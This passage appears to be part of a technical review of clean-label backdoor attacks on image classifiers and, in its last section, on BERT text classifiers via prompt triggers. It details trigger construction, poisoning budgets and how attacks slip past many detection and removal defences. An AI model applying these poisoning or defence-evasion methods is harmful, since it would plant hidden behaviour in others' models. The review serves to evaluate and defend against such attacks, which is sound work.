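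These figures are a poor guide to how well the older attacks work in the conditions they were designed for. Huynh and colleagues had measured 47.86% for Narcissus and 72.31% for COMBAT with only 25 poisoned pictures. Zeng and colleagues reported 85.81% for Narcissus on Tiny ImageNet after altering 0.05% of the data, nearly the same poisoning rate as 20 pictures in CIFAR-10.

Using 20 pictures instead of 25 is unlikely to explain a fall from 47.86% to 0.53%. The limit on pixel changes and details of training probably explain more of it. The strength of the trigger at test time also matters. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues doubled it for every attack except BAAT. COMBAT then rose to 48.73% on CIFAR-10 and 87.12% on CelebA, while Narcissus reached only 2.14% on CIFAR-10. Checkerboard still led on all four data sets. The comparison therefore supports the claim that Checkerboard needs fewer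 pictures than the other attacks under the same tight pixel limit, but it does not show that the older attacks are no longer a threat.

### Twenty-one defences

Yang and colleagues ran nine defences in the main text and twelve in an appendix, mostly on CIFAR-10 with the default 20 pictures. The defences that try to remove the backdoor had little effect on it. FT-SAM left an ASR of 94.81%. ABL left 97.63% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.24% to 91.37%, because it isolated clean pictures instead of poisoned ones. ABL relies on poisoned pictures having a lower loss than clean ones, but here their loss was as high or higher.

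Methods that test the finished model also missed the backdoor. The model spread BTI-DBF's altered pictures evenly over the ten classes, whereas a recovered trigger would have sent most of them to one class. MM-BD calculates the largest lead each class can gain over all the others, and an unusually large margin suggests that the class is a backdoor's target. The target class had a margin of 5.03, within the other classes' range of 4.73 to 5.96. The test returned p = 0.99, where a value near zero would have indicated a backdoor.

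Beatrix, which searches for poisoned pictures, flagged no class. REBACK, which tries to recover the trigger by subtracting the average of one group of pictures from that of another, also reported no backdoor. PoisonSpot found 5% of the poisoned pictures, or one of the 20, and wrongly flagged 73.84% of the clean ones. Percentages of so few pictures are coarse, but flagging pictures at random at the false-alarm rate would have caught about 15 of the 20. Unless the false alarms fell mainly in other classes, PoisonSpot was giving the poisoned pictures unusually low scores. Yang and colleagues instead explain the result as a failure to tell poisoned pictures from clean ones.

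Two methods checked incoming pictures for high-frequency patterns (rapid changes from one pixel to the next). FREAK detected 49.05% of the triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 13.86% of the clean ones. That false alarm rate is too high for most uses, though FREAK would block about half of an attacker's attempts. FAD detected only 3.14% of the triggered pictures. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the faintness of the trigger, so the figure may not hold if an attacker doubles the trigger's strength at test time.

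The results of the twelve appendix defences were similar.

| Defence | What it relies on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | One class has an unusually small candidate trigger | Index 0.96 (threshold 2) |
| DeBackdoor | A search by queries alone can rebuild the trigger | Candidate worked on 7% of pictures (threshold 90%) |
| BARBIE | The target class dominates the internal features | Flagged 2% of backdoored models and 7.3% of clean ones |
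| ESTI | Poisoned pictures have a low loss | ASR 97.23% |
| ANP | Backdoor neurons are sensitive to noise in the weights | ASR 95.51% |
| D3 | Moving the weights away from their trained values removes the backdoor | ASR 95.61% |
| Spectral Signatures | Poisoned pictures are outliers in the main direction of the features | Found 0%, wrongly flagged 15% |
| SCAn | The target class contains two subgroups | Score 0.48 (threshold 7.39) |
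| FLARE | Poisoned pictures form a dense cluster | Found 0% |
| Confusion Training | The model can still fit poisoned pictures amid false labels | Found 0%, wrongly flagged 1.6% |
| ASSET | Training can drive the losses of clean and poisoned pictures apart | Found 25%, wrongly flagged 38.53% |
| IBD-PSC | Triggered predictions stay confident when weights grow | Found 2.7%, wrongly flagged 5.15% |

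The Neural Cleanse result is what one would expect for a faint pattern that covers the whole picture.

Several of the 21 tests rely on the same assumptions, so their results are not independent. ABL and ESTI both depend on poisoned pictures having a low loss. Spectral Signatures, SCAn, FLARE and Beatrix all work only if poisoned pictures form a recognisable group among the model's features, and 20 pictures scattered among 5,000 hardly form a group. The small number of poisoned pictures may explain many of these failures better than the choice of pattern. Running the same detectors with several hundred checkerboarded pictures would distinguish between the two explanations.

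### Defenders who know the pattern

A defender who knows about the checkerboard can blur each picture before the model processes it. A Gaussian blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, so the alternating pixels of a checkerboard cancel out. With Yang and colleagues' medium setting (σ = 1.0 over a three-by-three square), less than 1% of the pattern's contrast remains. The blur reduced the attack success rate to 0.67%, even when the trigger was twice as strong, and lowered clean accuracy from 94.55% to 93.08%.

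Yang and colleagues then made each square of the checkerboard two pixels wide, which lets about 20% of the contrast survive the same blur, and poisoned 100 pictures instead of 20. The table compares the original and modified attacks against four filters on CIFAR-10. Mean filtering averages a square of pixels with equal weights, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and the DCT filter deletes the highest frequencies directly.

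| Filter | Clean accuracy (original attack) | ASR, original attack | ASR, coarser pattern | ASR, coarser pattern at double strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1.0 | 93.08% | 0.67% | 70.84% | 99.84% |
| Mean filter, 5 × 5 | 88.41% | 1.18% | 15.30% | 72.64% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 91.49% | 0.80% | 23.87% | 94.64% |
| DCT filter, 4 × 4 | 94.72% | 1.18% | 51.54% | 97.76% |

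The DCT filter stopped the original attack without lowering clean accuracy. To restore the attack, Yang and colleagues needed a different trigger, five times as many poisoned images and, for most filters, a stronger trigger at test time. The results on IN-100 were similar, although blurring was less effective there. The original attack still succeeded 42.31% of the time at a test strength of 24/255, and the coarser pattern succeeded 84.39% of the time.

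The attacker chose this trigger with the filters already known, and none of the filters was then redesigned to target squares two pixels wide. Zeng and colleagues had similarly adapted Narcissus. A simple frequency-based defence detected its original trigger, so they restricted the trigger to low frequencies. In practice, a data-poisoning attacker has to choose the pattern before the victim chooses a filter, although the attacker can raise the trigger's strength later.

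Yang and colleagues also have not shown that a single version of Checkerboard survives every test in the paper. The version with a pixel-wide checkerboard and 20 poisoned pictures got past the 21 defences but failed against ordinary filtering. The version with a coarser checkerboard and 100 poisoned pictures got past most of the filters, but they did not test it against the 21 defences, where the larger number of poisoned pictures might have been easier to find.

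Another adaptive defence, Checkerboard-Notch, measures how much of the checkerboard each incoming picture contains and subtracts that amount. The measure is

c(x) = ⟨x, Q⟩ / ‖Q‖²

where Q is the checkerboard and ⟨x, Q⟩ is the sum of the products of matching pixels. The subtraction lowered the ASR to 50.04%, but it returned to 89.19% at double strength and 99.78% at triple strength. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model still relies on the trigger after the subtraction. That does not explain why a stronger trigger should help. Adding αQ to a picture raises c(x) by exactly α, so full subtraction ought to cancel a trigger of any strength. The likely reason is clipping. A pixel that is already white can't become lighter, so the trigger is uneven across the picture and subtracting one uniform amount leaves traces, which grow as the trigger gets stronger. If so, a defender who estimated the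 checkerboard separately in each small region might do much better.

The remaining adaptive defence looks for a class with too many pictures with strong edges, using the same edge score that the attacker used to select pictures from IN-100. It picked out the wrong class on both CIFAR-10 and IN-100. The score could hardly have worked, because adding the trigger leaves it unchanged apart from clipping and border effects. The score uses Sobel filters, which compare the pixels on either side of a central one, and those two pixels are identical in a pixel checkerboard like the trigger.

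A more promising test would be to calculate c(x) for every training picture and inspect those with the largest values. If the fine grain of a clean CIFAR-10 picture were random noise of 10/255 per pixel, its c(x) would typically be about 0.3/255, because the noise averages out over 1,024 pixels, while a poisoned picture's would be about 10/255. The attacker chose the checkerboard because a weighted sum of pixels separates it well from natural pictures, and a defender can calculate the same sum. Yang and colleagues use c(x) only to clean incoming pictures, and do not search the training set with it in their adaptive tests. An attacker could switch to another pattern, but since random noise failed as a trigger, the defender might need to check only a limited family of regular patterns.

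## What do other recent attacks on image models claim?

A defender who knows about the checkerboard can search the training pictures for it, but five other recent attacks leave no single pixel pattern there. In GCB, the attacker changes only labels. InvLBA hides its trigger in artificially generated pictures, and MGHT varies part of its trigger from picture to picture. CLPBA uses a physical object that never appears in the poisoned photographs. In Poison-then-Hide, the victim's own data are clean, and the backdoor comes in a model the victim downloads. The researchers who designed the attacks reported all the results below.

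### GCB: changing only the labels

GCB, the label-only attack by Xu and colleagues, uses an image-generating network to find natural features. The attacker is a dishonest annotator who can see all or part of the training set and mislabel some of it, but cannot alter the images or influence the training process.

Earlier label-only attacks tended to damage clean accuracy. If an attacker relabels many pictures with a certain background as "bird", the model will also misclassify some ordinary test pictures with that background. FLIP, one such attack, often reduced clean accuracy by more than eight percentage points before its ASR passed 50%. Xu and colleagues therefore look for a feature so easy to learn that a few false labels are enough.

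The attack trains a generator to redraw a picture in one of two versions, set by a switch c that is 0 or 1. A second network is trained to distinguish redrawn pictures from real ones, which keeps both versions realistic. A third network, the recogniser Q, is trained to predict c, which pushes the two versions apart. All three networks also receive the picture's true class, to make the generator more likely to vary something other than the class. On most data sets the generator varied colour, and on handwritten digits it varied stroke thickness.

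The recogniser then scores every real picture outside the target class:

s(x, y) = Q(c = 1 | x, y) − Q(c = 0 | x, y)

The attacker relabels the pictures with the highest scores. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker runs a picture through the generator with c = 1. The feature is stronger in the generated pictures than in the relabelled ones, where it occurs naturally.

The poisoning rate in this work is a share of the pictures outside the target class. On CIFAR-100, a rate of 0.5% means about 248 pictures.

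| Share of non-target pictures relabelled | ASR on CIFAR-10 | ASR on CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100% | 96.7% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 92.1% |
| 0.1% | 98.5% | 45.9% |

The lowest rate on CIFAR-10 amounts to 45 false labels. When the attacker could see only a tenth of the training data, the ASR was 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100.

Xu and colleagues also prove that

ASR ≥ 1 − δ − ε

where δ is the model's error rate in assigning pictures like the relabelled ones to the target class, and ε measures how much the triggered pictures differ from the relabelled ones as a group. If δ were 0.05 and ε were 0.10, the ASR would be at least 85%. However, the bound may say little about the actual attack. The test-time trigger is stronger than the feature in the relabelled pictures, which probably helps the attack but makes ε larger.

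A strong colour change might also destroy the content of the picture. To check this, Xu and colleagues trained a new model on triggered CIFAR-10 pictures with their original labels. It reached an accuracy of 91.2%, compared with 93.9% for a model trained and tested on clean pictures. When they left the class information out of the generator, the backdoor's ASR was still 98.9%, but accuracy in the same check fell to 14.3%. A trigger can therefore achieve a high ASR even when it removes most of the information needed to recognise the object. The full version passes the check, but because the new model was trained on triggered pictures, the result does not show how an ordinary clean model would classify them.

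### Defences against GCB

The main comparison covers nine defences, with 1% of the non-target pictures relabelled. FLIP is included for reference.

| Defence | What it relies on | Clean accuracy (GCB) | ASR (GCB) | ASR (FLIP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABL | The model learns poisoned pictures early | 69.3% | 100% | 99.0% |
| D-BR | Poisoned pictures are more sensitive to transformations | 84.2% | 100% | 22.1% |
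| CLP | Backdoor channels are unusually sensitive | 92.4% | 100% | 20.6% |
| EP | Backdoor neurons have unusual activation patterns | 90.6% | 100% | 80.9% |
| NAB | A harmless planted backdoor can override the attacker's | 88.8% | 100% | 70.2% |
| ASD | Training can gradually separate poisoned pictures | 90.9% | 100% | 62.2% |
| MSPC | Predictions for poisoned pictures survive scaling | 91.5% | 23.9% | 17.2% |
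| REBACK | Group averages reveal the trigger | 88.7% | 71.6% | 39.7% |
| PIPD | Poisoned pictures can be isolated in stages | 91.8% | 87.7% | 66.9% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that only MSPC was effective against GCB. They say GCB resists the other defences because its training and test triggers differ, which undermines the assumption that poisoned pictures form a separate group in the model's features. This difference may also explain why ABL failed. The model soon responds to the strong trigger used at test time, but is slower to fit the relabelled training pictures, so their loss does not fall early enough for ABL to detect them.

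The supplement's results are less favourable to the attack. With 2,500 trusted clean images (5% of CIFAR-10), FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 1.8% and left clean accuracy at 92.7%, about the same as without a defence. SAU, which trains the model against adversarial changes to the input, reduced the ASR to 5.4%. PGBD, which works on the model's internal activations, reduced it to 21.1% but lowered accuracy by about seven points. FT-SAM had hardly any effect on Checkerboard, so a defence that fails against one stealthy attack may still work against another.

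Two defences also worked on CIFAR-100. DBD cut the ASR to 1.3%, although clean accuracy fell from 70.2% to 62.1%. DBD first learns visual features without labels, and Xu and colleagues suggest this may be why it works against an attack that consists entirely of false labels. CGD, an earlier defence by the same group, eliminated the backdoor with an accuracy of 68.6%, but it requires a pretrained CLIP model.

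Because GCB's poison is all in the labels, Xu and colleagues also tested it against five training methods designed to cope with label errors: self-paced learning, PRL, Bootstrap, DivideMix and MentorMix. On CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed at 100% with every method. On CIFAR-100, it ranged from 78.2% to 93.9%, compared with 96.7% without a defence. By comparison, self-paced learning cut the ASR of a strengthened version of FLIP from 78.2% to 9.4% on CIFAR-10. These methods are generally built for label errors that look like random noise, but GCB's false labels all go with the same visual feature, which gives the model a consistent rule to learn.

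CleanLab, which uses a model's predictions to find likely label errors, did not isolate the relabelled pictures either. The model was at least as confident in their false labels as in many correct ones. Xu and colleagues caution that this result applies only to the model, data and CleanLab settings they tested, and that other label cleaning could still work. A second human annotator, for example, would not have learned the attacker's rule. They recommend having several parties label and audit the data.

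Filtering input images does little to stop the attack. A blur that lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 40.7% left GCB's ASR at 100%, presumably because a broad colour change survives blurring better than a pixel-wide checkerboard does.

### InvLBA: poisoning generated pictures

An image generator can enlarge a small collection of training pictures. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who poisons the generated pictures. This attacker needs the original pictures and control over the generation, but does not control the victim's training. In the main tests, the attacker also knows what type of network the victim will use.

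The three data sets from the backdoor literature had only 100 original pictures per class. A method based on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produced four new pictures from each original. Xiang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class, which is about 2% of the whole training set when there are ten classes.

Older clean-label attacks mostly did worse when Xiang and colleagues applied them to generated pictures instead of the originals. Averaged over six data sets, the attack success rate fell from 22.70% to 7.86% for COMBAT and from 25.31% to 18.35% for Narcissus. Both attacks were already weak on the original pictures, so the small data sets and the strict limits on visibility account for much of their failure.

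Xiang and colleagues blame the further drop on what they call adversarial perturbation sensitivity (APS). Despite its name, APS is a measure of confidence. It is the average probability that a clean model gives to the target class when it sees pictures of that class with the trigger added:

APS = average of g_t(x + P(x)) over pictures x of the target class

Here g_t is the clean model's probability for target class t, and P(x) is the change the trigger makes to the picture. A high value means that the model still recognises the bird easily, so training does little to teach it the trigger.

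| Attack and pictures | APS on Pets | APS on ImageNet-10-S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older attack, original pictures | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Older attack, generated pictures | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| InvLBA, generated pictures | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The results support this explanation only in part, since something other than APS must account for much of the difference in ASR. On Pets, generation raised APS by just 0.01, yet COMBAT's ASR fell from 18.08% to 4.40% and Narcissus's from 32.44% to 11.15%. On ImageNet-10-S, InvLBA has a higher APS than COMBAT had on the original pictures, but its ASR is also much higher, at 72.44% compared with 40.89%.

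InvLBA puts the trigger into the generation process. Stable Diffusion turns a picture into a compact list of numbers, adds noise to the list, removes the noise over many steps and converts the result back into a picture. Partway through, the attacker changes the list z to

z′ = (1 + w)·z + b

where w and b are the same for every poisoned picture. The remaining steps then smooth the change into the picture, so that the same trigger produces different pixels each time. The attacker chooses w and b beforehand so that a surrogate model classifies the resulting pictures as the target class, and limits how far the list may move.

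The ASR averaged 71.74%. It was 98.27% on the small version of CIFAR-10 and 97.56% on the small version of CelebA, but only 39.91% on Cars, which has 196 classes. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Twenty people who knew what to look for tried to pick the one poisoned picture in each group of five. They were wrong 80.22% of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

The main results omit an important control, the ASR on a model trained without poison. The attacker optimises the trigger to make a surrogate classify inputs as the target class, so it may also work on a clean model. COMBAT's objective includes a term to prevent this, but InvLBA's does not. Some of the reported ASR may therefore come from an ordinary adversarial perturbation rather than a backdoor.

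### What InvLBA's error bounds promise

Xiang and colleagues describe their attack as having theoretical guarantees. The bound on its success comes from earlier work by Yu and colleagues. In simplified form, the expected loss when the model should assign a triggered picture to the target class is at most

λ · O( (training loss + model complexity)/α + √(ln(1/δ)/(Nα)) + ε + τ + (λ − 1)/λ )

where α is the poisoned share of the target class, N is the number of training pictures, δ sets the chance that the bound fails, and ε is the APS. The number τ measures how much the trigger's effect depends on the picture underneath, and λ measures how much the changes made to other classes differ from those made to the target class. If there is no such difference, λ is 1.

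All else equal, a lower APS lowers this ceiling. But the actual loss may not fall with it, and the O stands for a constant factor of unknown size. More training data shrinks the square-root term but not ε, which was 0.38 on ImageNet-10-S.

Xiang and colleagues also assume that λ and τ are the same for natural and generated pictures, although the definitions of both depend on the distribution of pictures. InvLBA changes each picture differently, so its changes to trucks may look quite unlike its changes to birds, which could make λ too large for the bound to be useful. They report values only for APS.

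A second bound covers errors on clean pictures. It is

(4 − 2α)/(1 − α) · (ξ + 2η) + terms that shrink as the data set grows

where ξ is the surrogate's error on the poisoned training set and η is how closely the victim's model can match the surrogate. At α = 0.2 the first factor is 4.5. If ξ were 0.05 and the match were perfect, the bound would allow an error of 0.225 even with unlimited data. The clean error is sure to approach zero only if ξ and η do too, and the terms that shrink are largest for small data sets, which are the reason for generating extra pictures in the first place. Neither bound says anything about a victim who uses a defence.

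The experimental evidence for the claim of "high robustness" is also weak, because it covers only two defences, neither tuned to the attack. DataElixir, which uses a diffusion model to clean the pictures, lowered the ASR from 98.27% to 78.28% on CIFAR-10-S, from 72.44% to 51.20% on ImageNet-10-S and from 97.56% to 81.50% on CelebA-S. Neural Cleanse did not flag the models on those three data sets.

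### MGHT: a shared trigger with a varying disguise

Every picture can carry the same trigger, or each can have its own. Pang, Ji and colleagues describe this choice as a dilemma in *Mask-Guided Hybrid Triggers for Robust Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*. Because a shared trigger is a single, stable pattern, it is easier for the model to learn than triggers that differ from picture to picture, but also easier for a defender to find.

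MGHT combines the two. The altered picture is

x′ = x + M·p(x) + (1 − M)·δ

where δ is the shared pattern and p(x) is a pattern made for this picture. The mask M holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and decides which pattern dominates there. One network draws the mask. A second network looks at the picture with the shared pattern already in place and fills in the rest.

On its own, the optimisation tends to rely on one of the two patterns and neglect the other. Pang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that applies unless the two patterns together outperform each one alone by a set margin on a surrogate model. As in COMBAT, they also require a clean model to keep classifying the triggered pictures correctly, so that the trigger does not become an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

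The attacker supplies the whole data set and can alter any target-class picture in it before release, but has no access to the victim's training. The limits on these alterations are generous. Pixels can change by up to 16/255, and the poisoning rate was 4% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 (a set of ten ImageNet classes), or about 40% of the target class. On CelebA the rate was 1.25%, or about 10% of the target class.

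| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10 | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-consistent | Shared | 98.77% | 82.44% | 100% |
| Narcissus | Shared | 92.12% | 38.22% | 100% |
| COMBAT | Per picture | 99.08% | 82.22% | 88.50% |
| BAAT | Per picture | 97.16% | 98.89% | 72.53% |
| Equal mix of both | Hybrid | 85.73% | 69.78% | 98.51% |
| MGHT | Hybrid | 99.69% | 87.78% | 99.97% |

These ASRs do not show a clear trade-off. The results on CelebA fit one, since both shared triggers had higher ASRs than both per-picture ones. But on ImageNet-10 the best attack was BAAT, whose trigger varies, and on CIFAR-10 COMBAT did slightly better than either shared trigger. MGHT is the most consistent of the six. Its design matters, because averaging two separately trained triggers worked much less well. Removing the penalty lowered the ASR on ImageNet-10 from 87.78% to 76.89%, but made little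 or no difference on the other two data sets.

The other half of the supposed trade-off is detection, but Pang and colleagues report defence results only for MGHT. Without results for a purely shared trigger under the same defences, it is hard to tell whether the varying part provides any protection. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices of 1.01, 0.52 and 1.53, all below its threshold, but it would often miss a faint shared pattern too. STRIP could not separate triggered from clean pictures. Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that matter most to a prediction, still highlighted the main object, so defences that look for a suspicious patch would find little. Fine-Pruning lowered the ASR and clean accuracy together.

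Scale-up detected the attack better than the description "difficult to detect" suggests. Its AUROC was 0.61 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on CelebA, compared with 0.5 for chance. On ImageNet-10 it was 0.285, which Pang and colleagues present as worse than random guessing, but a defender who knew about the attack could reverse the rule and get 0.715. Pang and colleagues did not test such a defender. They also did not run any method that searches the training set, although 2,000 altered pictures in a class of 5,000 should be much easier to find than Checkerboard's 20.

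### CLPBA: sunglasses as a trigger

Digital triggers require the attacker to edit the picture that reaches the model, which may be impossible if it comes straight from a security camera. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary objects as triggers instead. In its example, an employee puts on a particular pair of sunglasses and a face-recognition system identifies him as the chief executive. The backdoor is meant to work only for that employee, because others wearing similar sunglasses could otherwise activate it by accident and report the problem.

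The attacker can slightly alter some photographs of the chief executive, has photographs of the employee wearing the sunglasses, and knows which type of network the victim will train. The altered photographs keep their correct labels and do not show the sunglasses.

The most effective version relies on gradient matching. A gradient gives the direction in which training would change the model's weights. The attacker calculates the gradient g_a that would teach the model to recognise the employee in sunglasses as the chief executive. The attacker then adjusts the chief executive's photographs so that ordinary training on them produces a gradient g_p in nearly the same direction, by minimising

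1 − (g_p · g_a) / (‖g_p‖ ‖g_a‖)

This is zero when the two directions are identical. All the labels are correct, but training on the altered photographs moves the model towards the mistake the attacker wants.

Dao and colleagues collected 21,238 pictures of ten volunteers with seven kinds of accessory, and tested sunglasses as the trigger on five random pairs of people. With a budget of 16/255 and only 5% of the target person's photographs altered, the ASR was between 85.0% and 99.4%. At 8/255, one pair still reached 97.2%, but the other four ranged from 0% to 22.7%. Altering 10% of the photographs raised the ASR for three of those four, though none got far above 50%.

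The attack was much weaker on animals. With a tennis ball as the trigger, Dao and colleagues tried to make a model classify cats as foxes, kangaroos and three other mammals. Even when they altered 10% of the target class at 16/255, the ASR was between 10.3% and 36.3%. They suggest sunglasses work better because they cover the eyes, which are very important for recognising a face, while a tennis ball leaves most of the cat visible. The claim that physical clean-label attacks are a serious threat is therefore based largely on faces, from a data set of only ten people.

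For the pair that did best at 8/255, simply adding pictures of the target person in sunglasses gave an ASR of up to 81.5%, compared with 0% for the other pairs. Even with no such pictures added, the model made the mistake the attacker wanted 26.21% of the time. Dao and colleagues think the target person's own glasses resembled the trigger. Removing training pictures with strong trigger features sharply reduced the ASR for this pair, so checking carefully for such resemblances is a partial defence. Other objects or people can also activate the backdoor by accident, which remains a weakness of the attack. Dao and colleagues add a term to the optimisation to make this less common.

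They claim more generally that representative defences cannot easily stop CLPBA, because it breaks the assumptions behind them. Two of these assumptions clearly do not hold. Searching the training set for a repeated object will not find the sunglasses, because they are not in it. Trigger inversion looks for a change that makes the model assign many kinds of picture to one class, but this backdoor is supposed to work for only one person. However, a defender could look for the pixel changes of up to 16/255 in the altered photographs.

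### Poison-then-Hide: a backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

Many developers start from a pretrained encoder, a network that has learned to turn pictures into useful features, and fine-tune it on their own data. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply-chain attacker who publishes an encoder with an inactive backdoor. The backdoor activates when the victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean data.

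Earlier attacks of this type usually relied on the victim leaving part of the encoder unchanged or using it for a similar task. In one of them, Latent Backdoor, the ASR fell from 99% to 0% when the victim fine-tuned every layer. Poison-then-Hide has three stages:

1. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on data similar to what the victim is likely to use. The attacker then optimises a trigger that works on these copies but not on the original encoder.
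2. The attacker trains the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together, while keeping it close to the original.
3. The attacker trains it further until triggered pictures no longer lead to the target class. Some other class has to beat the target by a fixed margin.

Jin and colleagues suggest that learning the task and the backdoor together places both in the same features, so fine-tuning cannot easily erase the backdoor while improving performance on the task. In their experiments, encoders that learned the task better in the second stage also tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). Random noise and wave pattern triggers lost most of their effect during fine-tuning, so the choice of trigger also matters.

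One of the main tests used a ResNet-50 encoder pretrained on ImageNet. The victim fine-tuned it on RESISC, a collection of aerial and satellite pictures in 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target. The ASR was 99.51% after the second stage, 0.01% after the third and 87.05% after the victim's fine-tuning. The 0.01% ASR is weak evidence of how well the attacker had suppressed the backdoor, because the hidden model's clean accuracy on RESISC was only 2.09%, about what guessing would give.

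Jin and colleagues report two measures of attack success. The looser one, ASR, includes pictures that already belong to the target class. The stricter "flip" rate counts only pictures from other classes that the model put in a non-target class before the trigger was added. The two measures differ greatly on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images labelled "tumour" or "no tumour". On ResNet-50, Poison-then-Hide had an ASR of 91.94% and a flip rate of 71.81%. Latent Backdoor had an ASR of 57.02% and a flip rate of 1.89%, so almost all of its apparent success came from pictures that the model would have put in the target class anyway.

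The attacker also has to guess the victim's task fairly well. A ResNet-50 encoder prepared with RESISC data still had a flip rate of 87.46% when the victim fine-tuned it on UC Merced, another collection of aerial pictures that includes parking lots. With CLIP instead of ResNet-50, the rate was 48.91%. When the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the rate was only 0.04%, although both sets had the same ten digits as classes.

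Jin and colleagues tested seven defences, most of them in the RESISC setting. Neural Cleanse flagged one of five fine-tuned models, but the real target was not among its five most suspicious classes. DECREE, which reconstructs triggers from an encoder, flagged none. MARTINI, which retrains the model on reconstructed triggers, left an ASR of 81.50% after further fine-tuning. DeDe, which filters input images, rejected 79% to 89% of the clean ones.

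Further fine-tuning partly restored the backdoor after two repair methods had weakened it. Fine-Pruning lowered the ASR of the fine-tuned model to 20.13% but cut its accuracy from 92.87% to 61.69%. More fine-tuning restored the accuracy but raised the ASR to 47.63%. MIMIC, which trains a new model with guidance from a reference encoder, worked better when that encoder was clean. With a clean encoder, it reduced the fine-tuned model's ASR to 0.33%, which rose to only 6.70% after more fine-tuning. With a pruned copy of the backdoored encoder as the reference, the ASR rose to 25.06%. A victim who has a trustworthy encoder of the same kind can therefore remove most of the backdoor, but could also have used that encoder from the start.

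CLIP-Inspector was the clear exception. After Jin and colleagues adapted it to their setting, it flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and reduced the attack success rate to 2.15%, with a clean accuracy of 95.07%. It works only on CLIP, so a natural next step would be to test this attack against an equivalent defence for other encoders.

### The five claims compared

| Attack | Attacker's access | Budget | Data sets | Defences tried | Adaptive defender tried? | Independent re-test |
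| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCB | Labels only; sees all or part of the training set | 0.1% to 1% of non-target pictures relabelled | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (traffic signs), Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet | More than 20; FT-SAM, SAU, DBD and CGD worked | Yes, with label-noise training and CleanLab | Not searched |
| InvLBA | Original pictures and control of the generated ones | 20% of the target class | Small versions of CIFAR-10, ImageNet-10 and CelebA; Caltech-101, Cars, Pets | DataElixir, Neural Cleanse; neither stopped it | No | Not searched |
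| MGHT | Whole data set before release | 16/255; 40% of the target class (10% on CelebA) | CIFAR-10, ImageNet-10, CelebA | STRIP, Scale-up, Grad-CAM, Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning; Scale-up partly detected it | No | Not searched |
| CLPBA | Some target-class pictures, photographs of the trigger, type of network | 8/255 or 16/255; 5% or 10% of the target class | Faces of ten volunteers; animals | General claim about representative defences; removing trigger-like pictures helped in one case | Unclear | Not searched |
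| Poison-then-Hide | Full control of the encoder, plus data similar to the victim's | No poison in the victim's data | CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), ImageNet, RESISC, UC Merced, Camelyon17 | Seven; CLIP-Inspector worked on CLIP models | In part, with CLIP-Inspector adapted to the setting | Not searched |

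## Do clean-label attacks on language models survive the defences?

An attacker can poison an image by changing every pixel slightly, but changing a word in a text replaces it completely, which readers can see. A text trigger therefore needs to read naturally. Kirci and Gursoy tested four kinds of trigger on text classifiers: a whole sentence such as "I watched this movie", meaningless strings such as "cf" and "tq", a Biblical writing style, and a fixed grammatical structure. According to *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), clean-label attacks on text survive data cleaning and relabelling better than attacks with false labels, but often need up to ten times as much poisoned data.

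The usual text defences each suit a particular kind of trigger. ONION looks for words that make a text less fluent, using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds the text. Back-translation changes the wording by translating the input into another language and back. SCPD rewrites the input to fit a fixed grammatical structure. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) compared all three. ONION worked against rare-word triggers but had almost no effect on the paper's own clean-label attack, which inserts nothing. Back-translation lowered the attack success rate by 10 percentage points for the clean-label attack and by 25 for a word-substitution attack. SCPD lowered it by 36 points for an attack that used grammatical structure as its trigger.

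### ProAttack: the prompt as the trigger

Many text classifiers place each text in a template, or prompt, such as "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?", with a blank for the language model to fill. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) uses this prompt as the trigger. Its attack, ProAttack, gives one prompt to some of the target class's training texts and a different prompt to all the other texts. Every label stays correct, and neither prompt looks odd. Because the first prompt appears only with the target class, the model learns to connect the two. If the target class is "positive", the attacker can later put a negative film review into that prompt and the model will classify it as positive.

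The attacker has to influence the prompts both in training and in use. In *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (Help Net Security, March 2026), Zhao says that people often adopt shared templates, which an attacker could tamper with. But if a company writes its own prompt and users supply only the text, they cannot directly switch to the trigger prompt.

The press report is about a longer version of the work, *Clean-label backdoor attack and defence*, published in *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2025. The 2023 paper gives detailed results for two of the four defences in the later version. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a widely used language model, on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), OLID (offensive language) and AG's News (news topics). The table gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

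| Data set and model | No defence | ONION | SCPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2, BERT-base | 100% (91.68%) | 75.00% (89.23%) | 41.23% (75.45%) |
| SST-2, BERT-large | 99.92% (93.00%) | 81.35% (91.92%) | 31.91% (77.21%) |
| OLID, BERT-base | 100% (84.49%) | 97.48% (84.26%) | 98.91% (74.01%) |
| OLID, BERT-large | 100% (84.57%) | 99.58% (83.10%) | 98.74% (74.13%) |
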